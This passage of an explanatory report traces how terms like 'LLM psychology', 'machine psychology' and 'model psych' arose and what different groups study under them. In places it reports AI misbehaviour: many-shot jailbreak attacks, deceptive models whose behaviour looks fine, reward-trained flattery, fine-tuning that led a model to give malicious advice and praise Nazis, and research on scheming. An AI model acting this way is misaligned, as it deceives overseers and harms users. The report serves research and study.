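# "LLM psychology", "AI psychology" and "model psychiatry": where the terms came from and what each group means by them

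## What the terms refer to and where the words came from

"LLM psychology", "AI psychology", "machine psychology", "AI psychiatry" and "model psych" are names for the study of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using terms from the study of minds. Several groups have adopted this vocabulary since about 2020, but they disagree about what it covers. People use similar names for typing the opening of a story into a raw text predictor to see how it continues, giving a chatbot a personality questionnaire, and recording the numbers inside the network while the chatbot answers. A finding from one activity may not apply to the others. For example, a high agreeableness score on a questionnaire describes what the chatbot writes, but does not establish whether anything inside the network corresponds to agreeableness or whether the same network would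 write as agreeably in another character's voice.

### Predictor, character and internals

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They split an enormous body of writing into tokens, which roughly correspond to words, and train a neural network (a web of simple computing units whose connections change in strength during training) to take a sequence of tokens and output the next one. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, such as a recipe, a court transcript or a forum argument. Predicting text well can require facts, grammar, arithmetic and some planning ahead. Jack Lindsey, who leads the "model psych" team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made this point with a comparison in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (Lindsey, 2026). Sceptics often object that such a system only predicts the next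 word, and he agreed that it does, in the sense that a musician only plays the next note.

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot, or chat model, by formatting its input as a dialogue and then training it further. When a user asks who was president in 1950, the software places the question in an unfinished script between a human and an AI assistant, and the model writes the assistant's next line. According to Lindsey, a base model already does this fairly well, because the right answer is what an assistant in such a script would probably give. Post-training then adds many more examples of the assistant being clever and friendly, and refusing to lie or to help with a bioweapon. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) also describes a common procedure in which people score a sample of responses and developers use the scores to adjust the network.

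A persona is a character with fairly stable traits that a model produces in its text, and the assistant is one of them. If the script named Joan of Arc instead of the assistant, the model would write Joan of Arc's lines, though probably less well, since post-training has not refined that character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds on this idea. It proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, that post-training brings out and refines one of them, and that a person who talks to a chatbot is dealing with something like a character in a story. The paper offers behavioural and internal evidence, but this remains a theory. It relies on an older and less contentious distinction between the network that produces the text and the character who appears in it, though that distinction does not settle every case.

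An awkward case came up in 2023 in the comments on *Large Language Model Psychology*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. A model is given the transcript of a programming session in which a computer draws two random numbers and adds them, and the model writes the wrong sum. A commenter found it odd to say that a character had made the mistake, since the transcript contains only a program, and wanted LLM psychology to include the predictor's own failures. The series' author replied that errors of this sort fell outside LLM psychology, which was to concern itself with agent-like characters.

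Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it reads and writes. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and researchers can record all of them at every step, which neuroscientists cannot do with an animal's brain. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes abstract concepts as patterns in these numbers, and a "persona vector" as a pattern that controls a trait such as "evil". Lindsey gives the example of a model that had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, the patterns that go with "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. To test whether a pattern has any effect, researchers strengthen or weaken it and see whether the text changes. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept writing about the bridge.

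Research that explains behaviour from these internal computations is called interpretability. Its practitioners readily use mental language. Anthropic, for example, writes on its interpretability team's page that models "talk in words but think in numbers". Models do compute with numbers, but calling this thinking is an interpretation.

### Four groups and their objects

The people who explored base models worked directly with the predictor. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the "simulator", the model that predicts, from the "simulacrum", a character or thing that the model generates. The essay named the objects of study more than the field. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a later introduction to personas, recommends it as background.

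"LLM psychology" as the name of a field came from LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers write. Feuillade--Montixi (2023), in *Studying The Alien Mind*, presented it as a top-down way to explore models' cognition by studying their behaviour. An earlier post in the same series, *Preface to the Sequence on LLM Psychology*, compares interpretability to neuroscience, since both work from the bottom up, and says that research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) had no counterpart to psychology. A few months before these posts, the academic paper *Machine Psychology* (2023) had made nearly the same distinction. It proposes to study models through experiments from human psychology, and contrasts this with mechanistic interpretability, which analyses weights (the strengths of the connections) and activations.

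LessWrong and Anthropic both draw an analogy with the human sciences, but on LessWrong "psychology" means studying a model from the outside, while at Anthropic it includes studying the model's internals. Anthropic's psych team is part of its interpretability team and routinely looks inside the network. Lindsey also compares interpretability to neuroscience, but places the psych team at the border between cognitive neuroscience and psychology. According to Lindsey's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team studies the "internal basis" of introspection, situational awareness, personas and representations of emotion.

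| Group | Term | Object | Method | Dated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model explorers | "simulator", "simulacrum" | The predictor and the characters it generates | Open-ended prompting of base models | janus, *Simulators*, 2022 |
| LessWrong writers | "LLM psychology", "AI psychology" | Behaviour, chiefly that of characters | Observation and experiment through prompts | Feuillade--Montixi, December 2023 |
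| Academic psychologists | "machine psychology" | Behaviour | Experiments adapted from human psychology | *Machine Psychology*, March 2023 |
| Anthropic's interpretability researchers | "AI psychiatry", then "model psych" | Internals behind personas, emotions and introspection | Recording and altering activations | Lindsey, April 2026 |

The bottom entry in the last column is the weakest, because Lindsey describes what the team does in his interview, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have written a definition of "model psych" comparable to the LessWrong and academic ones.

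### Older vocabulary

A psychology of machines appeared in fiction long before there were machines it could apply to. Isaac Asimov's character Susan Calvin, chief robopsychologist at a robot manufacturer, first appeared in the story "Liar!" in May 1941. Krägeloh, Bharatharaj and colleagues (2022), in *The time is ripe for robopsychology*, trace the word "robopsychology" to Asimov's stories but date them to 1950, the year of the collection *I, Robot*. Their review of the academic literature found a confusion over terms much like the present one. Some researchers used "robot psychology" to mean the analysis of a robot's cognitive processes, and others used it to mean a robot's understanding of its own attitudes, while "robotic psychology" covered differences between people in how they deal with robots. A few used "robotic psychology" and "robopsychology" interchangeably. None of the 127 branches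 and interest groups of psychology on the reviewers' list mentioned robots. Their proposed definition covered both the machines and the people who encounter them, so it could not remove the ambiguity.

The exact phrase "AI psychology" dates back to at least 18 April 2001, though earlier uses may well exist. That day, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told a mailing list about a long draft on how to design a benevolent AI, and listed "human psychology and AI psychology" among its subjects. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed in June and set out to analyse how the two psychologies would probably differ and how far designers could choose the differences. Yudkowsky was writing about a hypothetical AI, and used the phrase to warn against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human. One section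 heading calls selfishness an evolved trait, which implies that a mind that did not evolve need not have it.

Marks and colleagues used the same phrase in 2026 to recommend nearly the opposite, "anthropomorphic reasoning about AI psychology". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky was writing about a mind that engineers would design, while Marks and colleagues were writing about a network that had learned its characters from human writing. But a reader who sees the phrase without its date could take it as support for either position.

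Another precursor used the name "machine behaviour" rather than "psychology". *Machine Behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), an article in *Nature*, called for a science of how AI systems behave, because such systems increasingly mediate social, economic and political life. In a Quanta interview that August, *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan said that an important aspect of machines concerns what they do rather than how people build them. He thought that he and his colleagues had named a field more than invented one, and that the name would help make it legitimate. LessWrong writers and academic psychologists later proposed similar methods for studying language models. The name "machine behaviour" implies less than "psychology", though, because a thing can behave without having a mind.

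### Meanings to set aside

The same words are used for several different topics. *The Mind in the Machine* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) sorts previous surveys that join psychology and language models into three groups: those that use models to advance psychological research, those that treat models as the subjects of psychological analysis, and those that borrow psychological ideas to make models work better. The terms in this report concern the second topic, models as subjects.

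"AI psychiatry" is most likely to be confused with the use of AI as a tool in human psychiatry. The University of Toronto's AI-M programme, for example, develops language models to help clinicians and researchers bring together information and notice patterns.

Psychologists can also use language models in place of human subjects. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) is a guide to doing this, and it warns about systematic biases, cultural limitations and answers that change with the wording of the prompt. For janus, "simulator" means the predicting network as an object of interest in itself, whereas psychologists who simulate participants want to learn about people. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) separates these two aims, calling the study of models themselves "GPT-ology" and the use of models as substitute respondents "silicon sampling".

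"AI psychosis" describes users rather than models. Dohnány and colleagues discuss delusional thinking, suicide and violence in people with emotional ties to chatbots, and propose that a user's beliefs and a chatbot's compliant replies can reinforce each other. To test this, they ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The researchers acknowledge that, because both parties were models, the result is better evidence of how a chatbot adapts to a paranoid partner than of what happens in patients. They use a chatbot's "belief" or "delusion" as shorthand for its capacity to play the part of someone who has one.

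### How established each phrase is

No published count seems to compare the phrases, and the kind of evidence for their use varies. "LLM psychology" has the clearest record of use. It is the name of the 2023 series on LessWrong, and writers with other purposes have since adopted it. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, uses it to mean a search for the right high-level abstractions to describe how models make decisions and draw inferences. That is compatible with the LessWrong definition but does not limit the subject to characters.

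"AI psychology" is used more as a category name. LessWrong has an *AI Psychology* tag, whose description defines the subject as understanding modern machine-learning systems from the top down. A 2025 copy of the tag page lists 16 posts. Of the 15 titles it displays, three contain "LLM psychology" and none contains "AI psychology". The tag was still receiving posts in March 2026.

"Model psychology" came before "LLM psychology" in the same circle but did not last. In a footnote to the preface of the LessWrong series, the author credits the phrase, with an "I think", to the user Buck, recalling that Buck said it at a presentation during an earlier round of the MATS programme. No dated text by Buck supports this recollection. The author dropped the phrase as too vague after the exchange about characters and predictors. In that exchange, the commenter also used "model psych" as the usual short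 name for studying any model as a black box, from its inputs and outputs alone. The abbreviation was therefore in use by 2023 for work that leaves out the internals. Anthropic's team now uses it for work on the internals, but nothing shows that the team took it from the earlier use.

"AI psychiatry" is less widely used. Field's Verge article *Anthropic studied what gives an AI system its 'personality'* (2025) reported that Anthropic was hiring for a team of that name, and by April 2026 Lindsey was calling the team "model psych". That same month, Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) used "psychiatry" in a more literal sense, describing how Anthropic had arranged for a psychiatrist to assess its model Claude Mythos over 20 hours. The psychiatrist assessed the model in conversation, which is different work from reading its activations.

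No known text defines the exact phrase "model psychiatry". The closest source is Lindsey's answer to a question about his job title. He joked that "model psych" stands for "psychology or psychiatry or psychic" and that no one really knows what it means. "Model psychiatry" is at most one expansion of an abbreviation that the team has not settled.

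## Base-model explorers and LessWrong writers

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model, and the people who explored it had trouble saying what they were talking to. Depending on the prompt, it could plan a border crossing for a smuggler or argue the customs officer's case. In September 2022, janus's essay *Simulators*, which came out of work at the AI safety company Conjecture, provided terms for describing this behaviour. The LessWrong writers who proposed a psychology of language models used some of the same terms, but they wanted a research programme, with methods and people trained to use them.

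### The predictor in *Simulators*

Theorists of AI alignment had mostly imagined an agent, a system whose behaviour follows from a goal. In such an agent, the thing that developers train is also the thing that acts. janus argued that this isn't true of GPT. The network only assigns probabilities to the next token, and software samples one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The text, rather than anything in this loop, determines who is speaking, so the speaker can change as the text does.

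The essay's main comparison is between the network and the laws of physics. The same physical laws govern a person pursuing a goal and a rock rolling downhill, and what happens depends on the starting state. In the comparison, the network corresponds to the laws, the prompt to the starting state, and the characters to some of the things the laws act on. The essay therefore calls the network a simulator and each character a simulacrum. A simulacrum can have goals and make plans, but it can also disappear when the scene changes, and the network can write the lines of two enemies in the same scene. janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of competence up to the model's own limit. For instance, a strong predictor of chess games could write out a beginner's blunders.

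The essay likens GPT to an agnostic politician who can argue for any hardline belief but has "no psychic unity within him". janus included passages generated by GPT-3 in the essay, so the wording may be the model's. Shortly after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers had similarly compared it to a chameleon, or to an engine that could drive many agents. janus describes GPT as a simulator only to the extent that training has produced a system that predicts and does nothing else, and reasons from the training objective more than from experiments.

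The essay's key terms come from simulation and statistics, and the label "psychology" seems to have come mostly from other people. *LLMs roleplay characters* uses it, and Jan Kulveit, who published a psychological model of chatbots in 2024, described that model as a more digestible alternative to janus's approach. A later exploratory work, *A conversation with Anima Labs*, speaks of the "phenomenology" of language models and criticizes an academic "behaviourist establishment" for discounting what models report about themselves. Phenomenology concerns experience as the subject has it, so the term implies more than "simulacrum" does. A model's description of its own states is evidence about them only if the model can introspect with some accuracy, which the conversation treats as an open question.

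### The calls of 2022

Four months before *Simulators*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a post calling for "black-box" investigators, who would learn how language models work from their behaviour alone. He is the Buck whom the LessWrong series credits with the phrase "model psychology". His post used a related phrase, "AI psychologist", for what he thought might one day be an economically important occupation. He argued that if interpretability is the neuroscience of language models, an empirical psychology of them would be useful too, an analogy the LessWrong series repeated in 2023. Shlegeris thought the work would suit analytical people who love language but not mathematics or computer science, and he offered to fund some of them for at least a few months.

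One hoped-for use was to find inputs that would tempt a model into bad behaviour, so that developers could train against them. A commenter objected that deception is a hard problem because a deceptive model's behaviour looks fine. This limits any method that doesn't examine a model's internals, although it applies less to models that deceive clumsily. Another commenter expected knowledge of particular models to be useless within months or years, when new models replaced them. Someone, apparently Shlegeris, guessed in reply that some of it would carry over, because models of similar predictive skill probably learn roughly the same features of English.

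Shlegeris had in mind a psychology largely about the predictor. Another reply, apparently also by Shlegeris, gives an example of an interesting question: how much less reliably does a model repeat a name that occurred 100 tokens earlier than one that occurred 50 tokens earlier? This question doesn't involve a character, and the LessWrong series of 2023 would exclude such questions.

Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons, took up the idea within months. Its call for participants, *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon*, credits Shlegeris's post and invites readers to "become the AI psychologist of the future". Judges would score each project on five criteria, including whether it might guide the "field" of AI Psychology (the quotation marks are the organisers'). Relevance to alignment carried twice the weight of any other criterion. In the comments, one organiser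 wondered about calling the subject "Xenocognitive Psychology", since it dealt with such strange neural beings.

Fifteen people submitted seven projects to a weekend hackathon on language models. In one of them, described in *Results from the language model hackathon*, Sabrina Zaki, Luke Ring and Aleks Baskakovs tested whether friendliness makes a model less truthful. They told GPT-3 that the assistant was always truthful and always corrected false statements. In two other versions, they added that it was "very friendly" or "very agreeable". They then gave it plainly false claims, such as that eggs are vegan, worded with varying enthusiasm to resemble ordinary chat. The assistant described only as truthful gave more truthful answers than the friendly and agreeable versions.

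The network was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the description. janus's distinction suggests that because friendly people in human writing often let small errors pass, a good prediction of a friendly assistant's reply will sometimes leave such errors uncorrected. But the result could also occur if any extra instruction weakens the instruction to be truthful. Adding an irrelevant description, such as "very tall", would help to distinguish the two explanations. Neither requires the network itself to have an agreeable temperament.

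### The method of 2023

*Studying The Alien Mind*, which Feuillade--Montixi wrote with Kees, turned this kind of exercise into a general method. As well as cataloguing behaviour, they proposed to infer the hidden variables that produce it, as psychologists do with people. They drew on animal research, where they saw two traditions. Experimenters such as Pavlov and Skinner controlled as many variables as they could and tested narrow hypotheses. Field workers such as Jane Goodall, who spent years among wild chimpanzees, mostly observed and rarely intervened. Control makes results easier to repeat but restricts what the researcher can notice. Feuillade--Montixi and Kees thought that machine-learning researchers undervalued field work, partly from a justified worry about reading too much into what models write.

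Researchers can join the two traditions more closely with language models than with animals. A researcher who sees an odd reply can save the conversation up to that point, change one word, and let the model continue from there, whereas an ethologist who sees a crow do something odd cannot return it to its earlier state. By repeating this, the researcher builds a tree of alternatives and finds which parts of the text the behaviour depends on. The hackathon's truthfulness test works this way, varying the adjective. Researchers can also compare copies of a model from different stages of training, or train copies with and without particular examples.

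Branching makes it easy to find hypotheses, including false ones. Models choose their words partly at random, so someone who tries forty prompts and remembers only the three that worked may be seeing only chance. A commenter on Shlegeris's post had already pointed out that OpenAI's interface showed one reply at a time, which might be a lucky or an unlucky one. Feuillade--Montixi and Kees treated exploration as a first stage that narrows down the hypotheses before a larger experiment tests them. They also warned that a company can change the model behind its public interface without telling anyone, in which case nobody can repeat the original observation.

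They also asked for "species-specific" tests. The primatologist Frans de Waal tells how scientists once concluded that humans are uniquely good at recognising faces, after testing other primates mostly on human faces. The other primates did very well on faces of their own species. Feuillade--Montixi and Kees argued that a language model's natural habitat is the continuation of text, and that a test that ignores this may measure the wrong thing. In one of the hackathon projects, Lucas Jun Koba Sato gave a model a human test in which the test-taker judges whether nonsense syllogisms ("All trees are fish. All fish are horses") are validly reasoned. The model never did well. It leaned towards answering "poor reasoning" when the prompt included a cue about the task and "good reasoning" when the prompt included worked examples, so a score from such a test partly reflects how the prompt is laid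 out.

They mainly criticized an Anthropic study, which had reported that a model became more likely to believe in gun rights, be politically liberal and subscribe to Buddhism after training on human feedback. Anthropic's researchers had tested this by asking the model whether a given statement was something it would say. Feuillade--Montixi and Kees replied that the question itself shapes the kind of answer the model predicts, and that most of the model's training had nothing to do with answering questions. Since a suitable prompt can produce a character with almost any views, they saw no sense in treating the model as one coherent person with beliefs.

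This is a strong objection to the claim that the model believes in gun rights. It is weaker against the more modest claim that training changed the assistant's default answers. Most chatbot users receive those default answers, so a change in them matters whether or not anything in the network counts as a belief. The same doubt applies to the test batteries that academic psychologists give to models.

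### Whether the predictor is a mind

*Studying The Alien Mind* implies that there is a mind to study, which a commenter on LessWrong denied. The commenter accepted that the characters are human-like enough for psychology, but thought "mind" misleading for the predictor because the word suggests that the system has goals. The commenter argued that the same kind of network, trained on astronomical data, would simulate stars extremely well and have no goals, and that a language model simulates minds only because people with minds wrote its training text. The commenter compared the predictor to a stage that automatically generates animatronic actors. On this view, experiments showing that the actors resemble humans show little more than that the replica is accurate, and the interesting cases are those where the replica fails.

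One of the two authors, giving a personal view, replied that people also behave differently with their families and in front of an audience, yet each still counts as having one mind. The author also called for studying the simulator "and not just the simulated minds", which is hard to reconcile with the series excluding the predictor's own errors. The series never settled firmly on one object of study, and LessWrong's AI Psychology tag does not require writers to choose one.

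The author then agreed to say "cognition" instead of "mind" for the time being, and accepted that it makes no sense to look for a puppeteer behind the actors of a present-day base model. But chat models might be different. The commenter had described further training as a change in which actors the stage tends to produce. While defending this view, the commenter conceded that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, could create something more like a puppeteer, with a tendency to flatter users because flattery earned reward. The disagreement was now about whether post-training only makes one character more likely or adds a lasting disposition that shapes every character. Janus's account covers chatbots as well as base models in the first case, but needs an extra part in the second.

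### A character that stays

Kulveit's three-layer model of December 2024 added such a part. It describes chat models, mainly Claude, and is based on long interaction with them. Kulveit wrote it with Claude as a co-author, called it deliberately anthropomorphic, and placed it closer to psychology than to neuroscience.

The surface layer consists of near-reflexes, such as stock cautious phrases triggered by a sensitive keyword. Kulveit compares them to a diner answering a waiter's "enjoy your meal" with "you too". The character layer beneath it is a stable pattern that makes some replies far more likely than others, much as readers of *The Lord of the Rings* can rely on Gandalf not to start dismissing magic as superstition. The bottom layer, the "predictive ground layer", models everything in the text, including the user, and does not have values in the way the character does.

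The ground layer in Kulveit's model is close to janus's simulator, and the character began as a simulacrum. In *Simulators*, a character exists for as long as the text supports it, and the network would as readily write its opposite. In Kulveit's model, the trained character lasts longer, returning in each new conversation and often overriding the reflexes above it. A year later, a reviewer, apparently Kulveit, complained that readers keep equating the model with janus's, and said that such characters have turned out deeper and more distinctive than "just any role". Marks and colleagues later gave the assistant a similarly central place in the persona selection model.

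The evidence for three separate layers is thin. Kulveit points to "many-shot" attacks, in which a user writes a very long invented dialogue of an assistant answering harmful questions, then adds a harmful question of their own. With enough examples, the model answers it, which Kulveit interprets as the ground layer overriding the character. A plain simulator would also answer, because after so many examples a compliant assistant is the best prediction. Kulveit even attributes the character's stability to out-of-character replies being improbable, an explanation janus could accept. Claude's part in the writing adds no independent support, and Kulveit warned that such frameworks tend to be self-fulfilling because models are good at completing whatever pattern a user assumes.

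The distinction is still useful for interpreting tests. A test of what the Claude character knows about its own situation gives only a lower bound on the awareness the network could support, because another character might show more. Kulveit also speculated, calling it a "pet idea", that the ground layer might recognise an experiment as staged when the character did not.

### Wider use in 2025

In 2025 the phrase "LLM psychology" reached a much larger audience with a looser meaning. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a lecture for the general public, OpenAI co-founder Karpathy (2025) uses it for the "emergent cognitive effects of the training pipeline". The first effect he discusses is hallucination, when a model generates made-up information. He asked Falcon 7B, an old and small model, about Orson Kovats, a name he had invented. Its answers described Kovats as a science-fiction author,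 then a 1950s television character, then a minor-league baseball player.

Karpathy's explanation starts from the training data. The people who write example answers to questions like "Who is X?" know the answer or look it up, so the model learns to answer such questions confidently. He supposes that something in the network may represent that the name is unfamiliar, but that nothing connects this to the words "I don't know". Meta reduced the problem in its Llama 3 models by testing them to find questions they could not answer correctly, and adding training examples in which the right response was to admit not knowing. This account draws on behaviour, training and a guess about internals, whereas Shlegeris's black-box investigator would have had only behaviour. It also doesn't require the model to have a lasting character. Karpathy tells listeners to think of ChatGPT's answer as a simulation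 of the kind of skilled person a company hires to write examples.

Karpathy used the phrase again in June 2025 when describing "context engineering", the practical skill of giving a model the right information for a task. He called it partly an art because it takes an intuition for the "LLM psychology of people spirits" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

That same month, the podcast AXRP used the phrase in an episode title, *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology* (2025). Evans directs TruthfulAI, a non-profit that an 80,000 Hours host introduced in a 2026 interview as "studying the psychology of large language models". In the group's best-known experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o, a chat model, a little further on examples in which the assistant gives users code with security holes and does not mention them. The model then sometimes behaved badly on unrelated subjects, giving malicious advice and even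 praising Nazis. This did not happen when the researchers used secure code instead, and it mostly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

Evans explains the result through the assistant's personality. The model simulates an assistant, and the new examples are evidence of what that assistant is like. Human writing contains many characters who are bad in general and few who are malicious only when they write Python, so a generally bad character is the more likely explanation for the examples. Evans stresses that nobody has a full explanation, but some LessWrong writers have taken the group's results as strong support for janus's theory. The results fit it well, because the trained model produced a mixture of characters, sometimes the old helpful assistant and sometimes one of several bad ones. They also fit Kulveit's account, since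 a small amount of training altered a character that appears across conversations. The method is closer to Feuillade--Montixi and Kees's proposal to vary the training examples than to anything the explorers of GPT-3 could do by prompting.

### The ape-language comparison

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute look to animal research for mistakes to avoid, rather than for methods to copy as Feuillade--Montixi and Kees had. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

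The criticism is aimed at scheming research and applies unevenly to LLM psychology. Field study produces anecdotes by design, and readers learn little from a striking conversation with a chatbot until they know how many dull ones the researcher left out. The 2023 method is only as reliable as the experiments that follow the exploration. The criticism applies much less to Evans's work, because it compares models whose training differs in one respect and counts the results. The charge of over-attribution applies most to writers who treat the model as a companion in the research. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* (2026), a LessWrong post that revives the idea of field study, proposes that contexts conducive to friendship are probably better for alignment. That may be true of how models behave, but "friendship" implies much that a record of behaviour cannot establish. Both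 janus and Kulveit did offer theories, but neither made theirs precise enough to identify which observations would count against it.

Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* draws nearly the opposite lesson from animal research to the one Summerfield and colleagues draw, though it isn't a reply to them. It describes how scientists long denied that animals had complex minds, because they wanted to be rigorous and feared anthropomorphism, and were then surprised by apes, crows, octopuses and honey bees. Goodall's career partly supports both lessons. Her contemporaries criticised her for interpreting chimpanzees through her own feelings, but she also discovered that they use tools. Other scientists could accept the tool use without accepting her view of what the animals felt.

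## Academic psychologists: human experiments and tests given to models

Academic psychologists had less need to invent a method than the LessWrong writers did, because psychology already had many experiments and questionnaires that work through written language. They give a model the same instructions and questions that human participants received, then compare its answers with the human data. Most objections to the method concern that comparison, since a test validated on people may measure something else, or nothing, in a language model.

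### GPT-3 as a participant

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the largest version of GPT-3 twelve short problems from classic experiments. One describes Linda, who is outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but many people choose it, and so did GPT-3. It answered six of the twelve problems correctly and made common human errors on the other six. Some of the original problems offered only the right answer and the popular wrong one, so any answer would have counted as human-like. Binz and Schulz added a third option to these that people would be unlikely to choose.

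GPT-3 made mistakes when the problems were changed slightly. In one problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, which most people don't. When the same cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K. In another problem, which stated that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green, it gave a 20% chance that a cab in an accident was black. Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3's training text included the famous versions of the problems, and they did not accept the twelve human-like answers as evidence that it could pass for a human participant.

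They therefore had a program generate new problems. GPT-3's performance varied across tasks in ways that a single accuracy score would have hidden. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, it did better than chance but worse than people, and it showed three of six known human biases, such as preferring a sure gain to a risky one that is worth slightly more on average. In a game with two slot machines, it did as well as people when it had only one free choice, but it showed no sign of deliberately trying the machine it had less information about. It failed a causal reasoning task altogether.

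Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave GPT-3 the 60-item HEXACO personality questionnaire and a 21-item scale of values. They presented each item separately at eleven settings of "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choices are, and collected 100 answers per item at every setting above zero. GPT-3's average personality scores were mostly close to published human ones. For honesty-humility, it averaged 3.75 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for men in a community sample. On the values scale, it rated all ten values as more important than people do, and its answers resembled human ones only when the prompt included its earlier responses.

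GPT-3's answers also included an age, which averaged 27.5 but fell from 33 at the lowest temperature to about 26 at the highest. This makes little sense if the answers describe one person, and fits better with janus's account, in which many characters answer and the average describes the group. Comparing the spread of human and GPT-3 scores has the same problem, because the human scores vary from person to person, while GPT-3's vary across repeated samples from one network.

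### Hagendorff's "machine psychology"

Hagendorff grouped studies like these under one name in *Machine Psychology*, first released in March 2023. He distinguished the field from benchmarking, in which developers score models on set tasks, mainly to improve them. Researchers in machine psychology try to find out how a model reasons and what traits it shows, whether or not that helps improve it. Hagendorff drew on many branches of psychology. He took tests of stereotypes and conformity from social psychology, and tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else believes, from developmental psychology. He also drew on clinical psychology, using an earlier study in which researchers gave GPT-3 a questionnaire on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

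Hagendorff's rules for prompts address the weaknesses that Binz and Schulz had found. He advises researchers to reword published tests, because the originals may be in a model's training data, and to try many variants of each task, because a result from one wording is weak evidence. He also advises them to guard against technical biases, such as GPT-3's tendency to favour answers that appear near the end of the prompt. He expected the field to have a replication crisis like the one in human psychology. An experiment on a model can take minutes, so researchers can keep changing the wording until they get the result they want.

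He also recommends adding phrases such as "Let's think step by step" to prompts to improve a model's reasoning. This suits studies of what a model can do at its best, but in a study of its usual behaviour it changes the behaviour being measured.

The August 2024 version, which Hagendorff wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind and the German research centre Helmholtz Munich, is organised around four research areas: heuristics and biases, social interaction, language, and learning. It also warns about relying on what models report about themselves. In both versions the evidence consists of inputs and outputs, though the later one allows researchers to infer the mechanisms behind a behaviour from the pattern of answers. The definition still excludes internal analysis, so it would not cover Anthropic's "model psych".

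Researchers have practical reasons for leaving out the internals. In the 2024 talk *Understanding the behavior of large language models using tasks from cognitive science*, Griffiths pointed out that limited access often forces researchers to judge models by behaviour alone, as cognitive scientists have long done with human minds. Binz and Schulz note that psychologists design experiments to distinguish between different ways of solving a task, which a benchmark score does not do.

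Hagendorff also defends using mental terms for models. Psychologists explain people's behaviour with these terms although they cannot match each one to a particular set of neurons, so he doesn't think the same gap is a reason to reject them for models. But the terms are useful for people largely because they predict behaviour. For example, someone who scores high on extraversion will probably talk more at a party. Researchers have to test whether a model's scores predict anything comparable.

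### What one questionnaire item measures

The HEXACO includes the statement "I sometimes feel that I am a worthless person", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing lowers the extraversion score. Suppose a chat model answers 1.

Reliability is the stability of a score when the test is repeated. At temperature zero the model will answer 1 every time, but only because the randomness has been switched off. A better check is to rephrase the statement, or to reverse the scale so that 1 means "strongly agree", in which case a reliable model would answer 5. One study of personality tests found models that failed this check, and others that chose the same option whatever the question.

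Construct validity is how well a test measures the trait it is said to measure. Psychologists count the item about feeling worthless towards extraversion because people who feel worthless tend to be less outgoing. The chat model may answer 1 because developers trained its assistant character to sound cheerful, in which case the answer might not be related to anything else the model does. To establish validity, researchers would have to show that the score is related to other behaviour, such as how the model describes itself in a long conversation about failure.

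A test is contaminated if it was in the model's training text. The HEXACO personality questionnaire is published, so a model may have learned its items along with typical answers. Rewording the items reduces this risk, but the new wording may not measure what the original did.

Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, turned such concerns into seven requirements, based on psychologists' standards for testing people. A test should be reliable, valid, suited to the model's input and output, and absent from its training data. It should also be valid for every model compared and in every language used, and researchers should report its use openly enough for others to repeat it. They applied the requirements to 25 studies from 2022 and 2023, including both of the GPT-3 studies. None met all seven, even though the marking was lenient and evidence of just one form of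 validity earned the top grade for that requirement. Nine studies had altered the original items in case the models had seen them in training, but only one showed that the altered items still worked.

Löhn and colleagues advise against any comparison of human and model scores, which would rule out much of what the field set out to do. Their advice is more persuasive for questionnaires than for reasoning tasks. In a task such as choosing between gambles, one option is worth more no matter who is choosing, and a program can generate gambles that no model has seen. The questionnaire item about worthlessness, however, has no right answer and gets its meaning entirely from how people respond to it.

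In the most thorough attempt at validation in their sample, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) compared models' questionnaire scores with the personality that a separate, psychologically validated tool detected in text the models wrote. The two agreed better for larger models with instruction training. This goes beyond self-report, but a model's writing is only indirect evidence of how it makes decisions.

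### Whether scores predict behaviour

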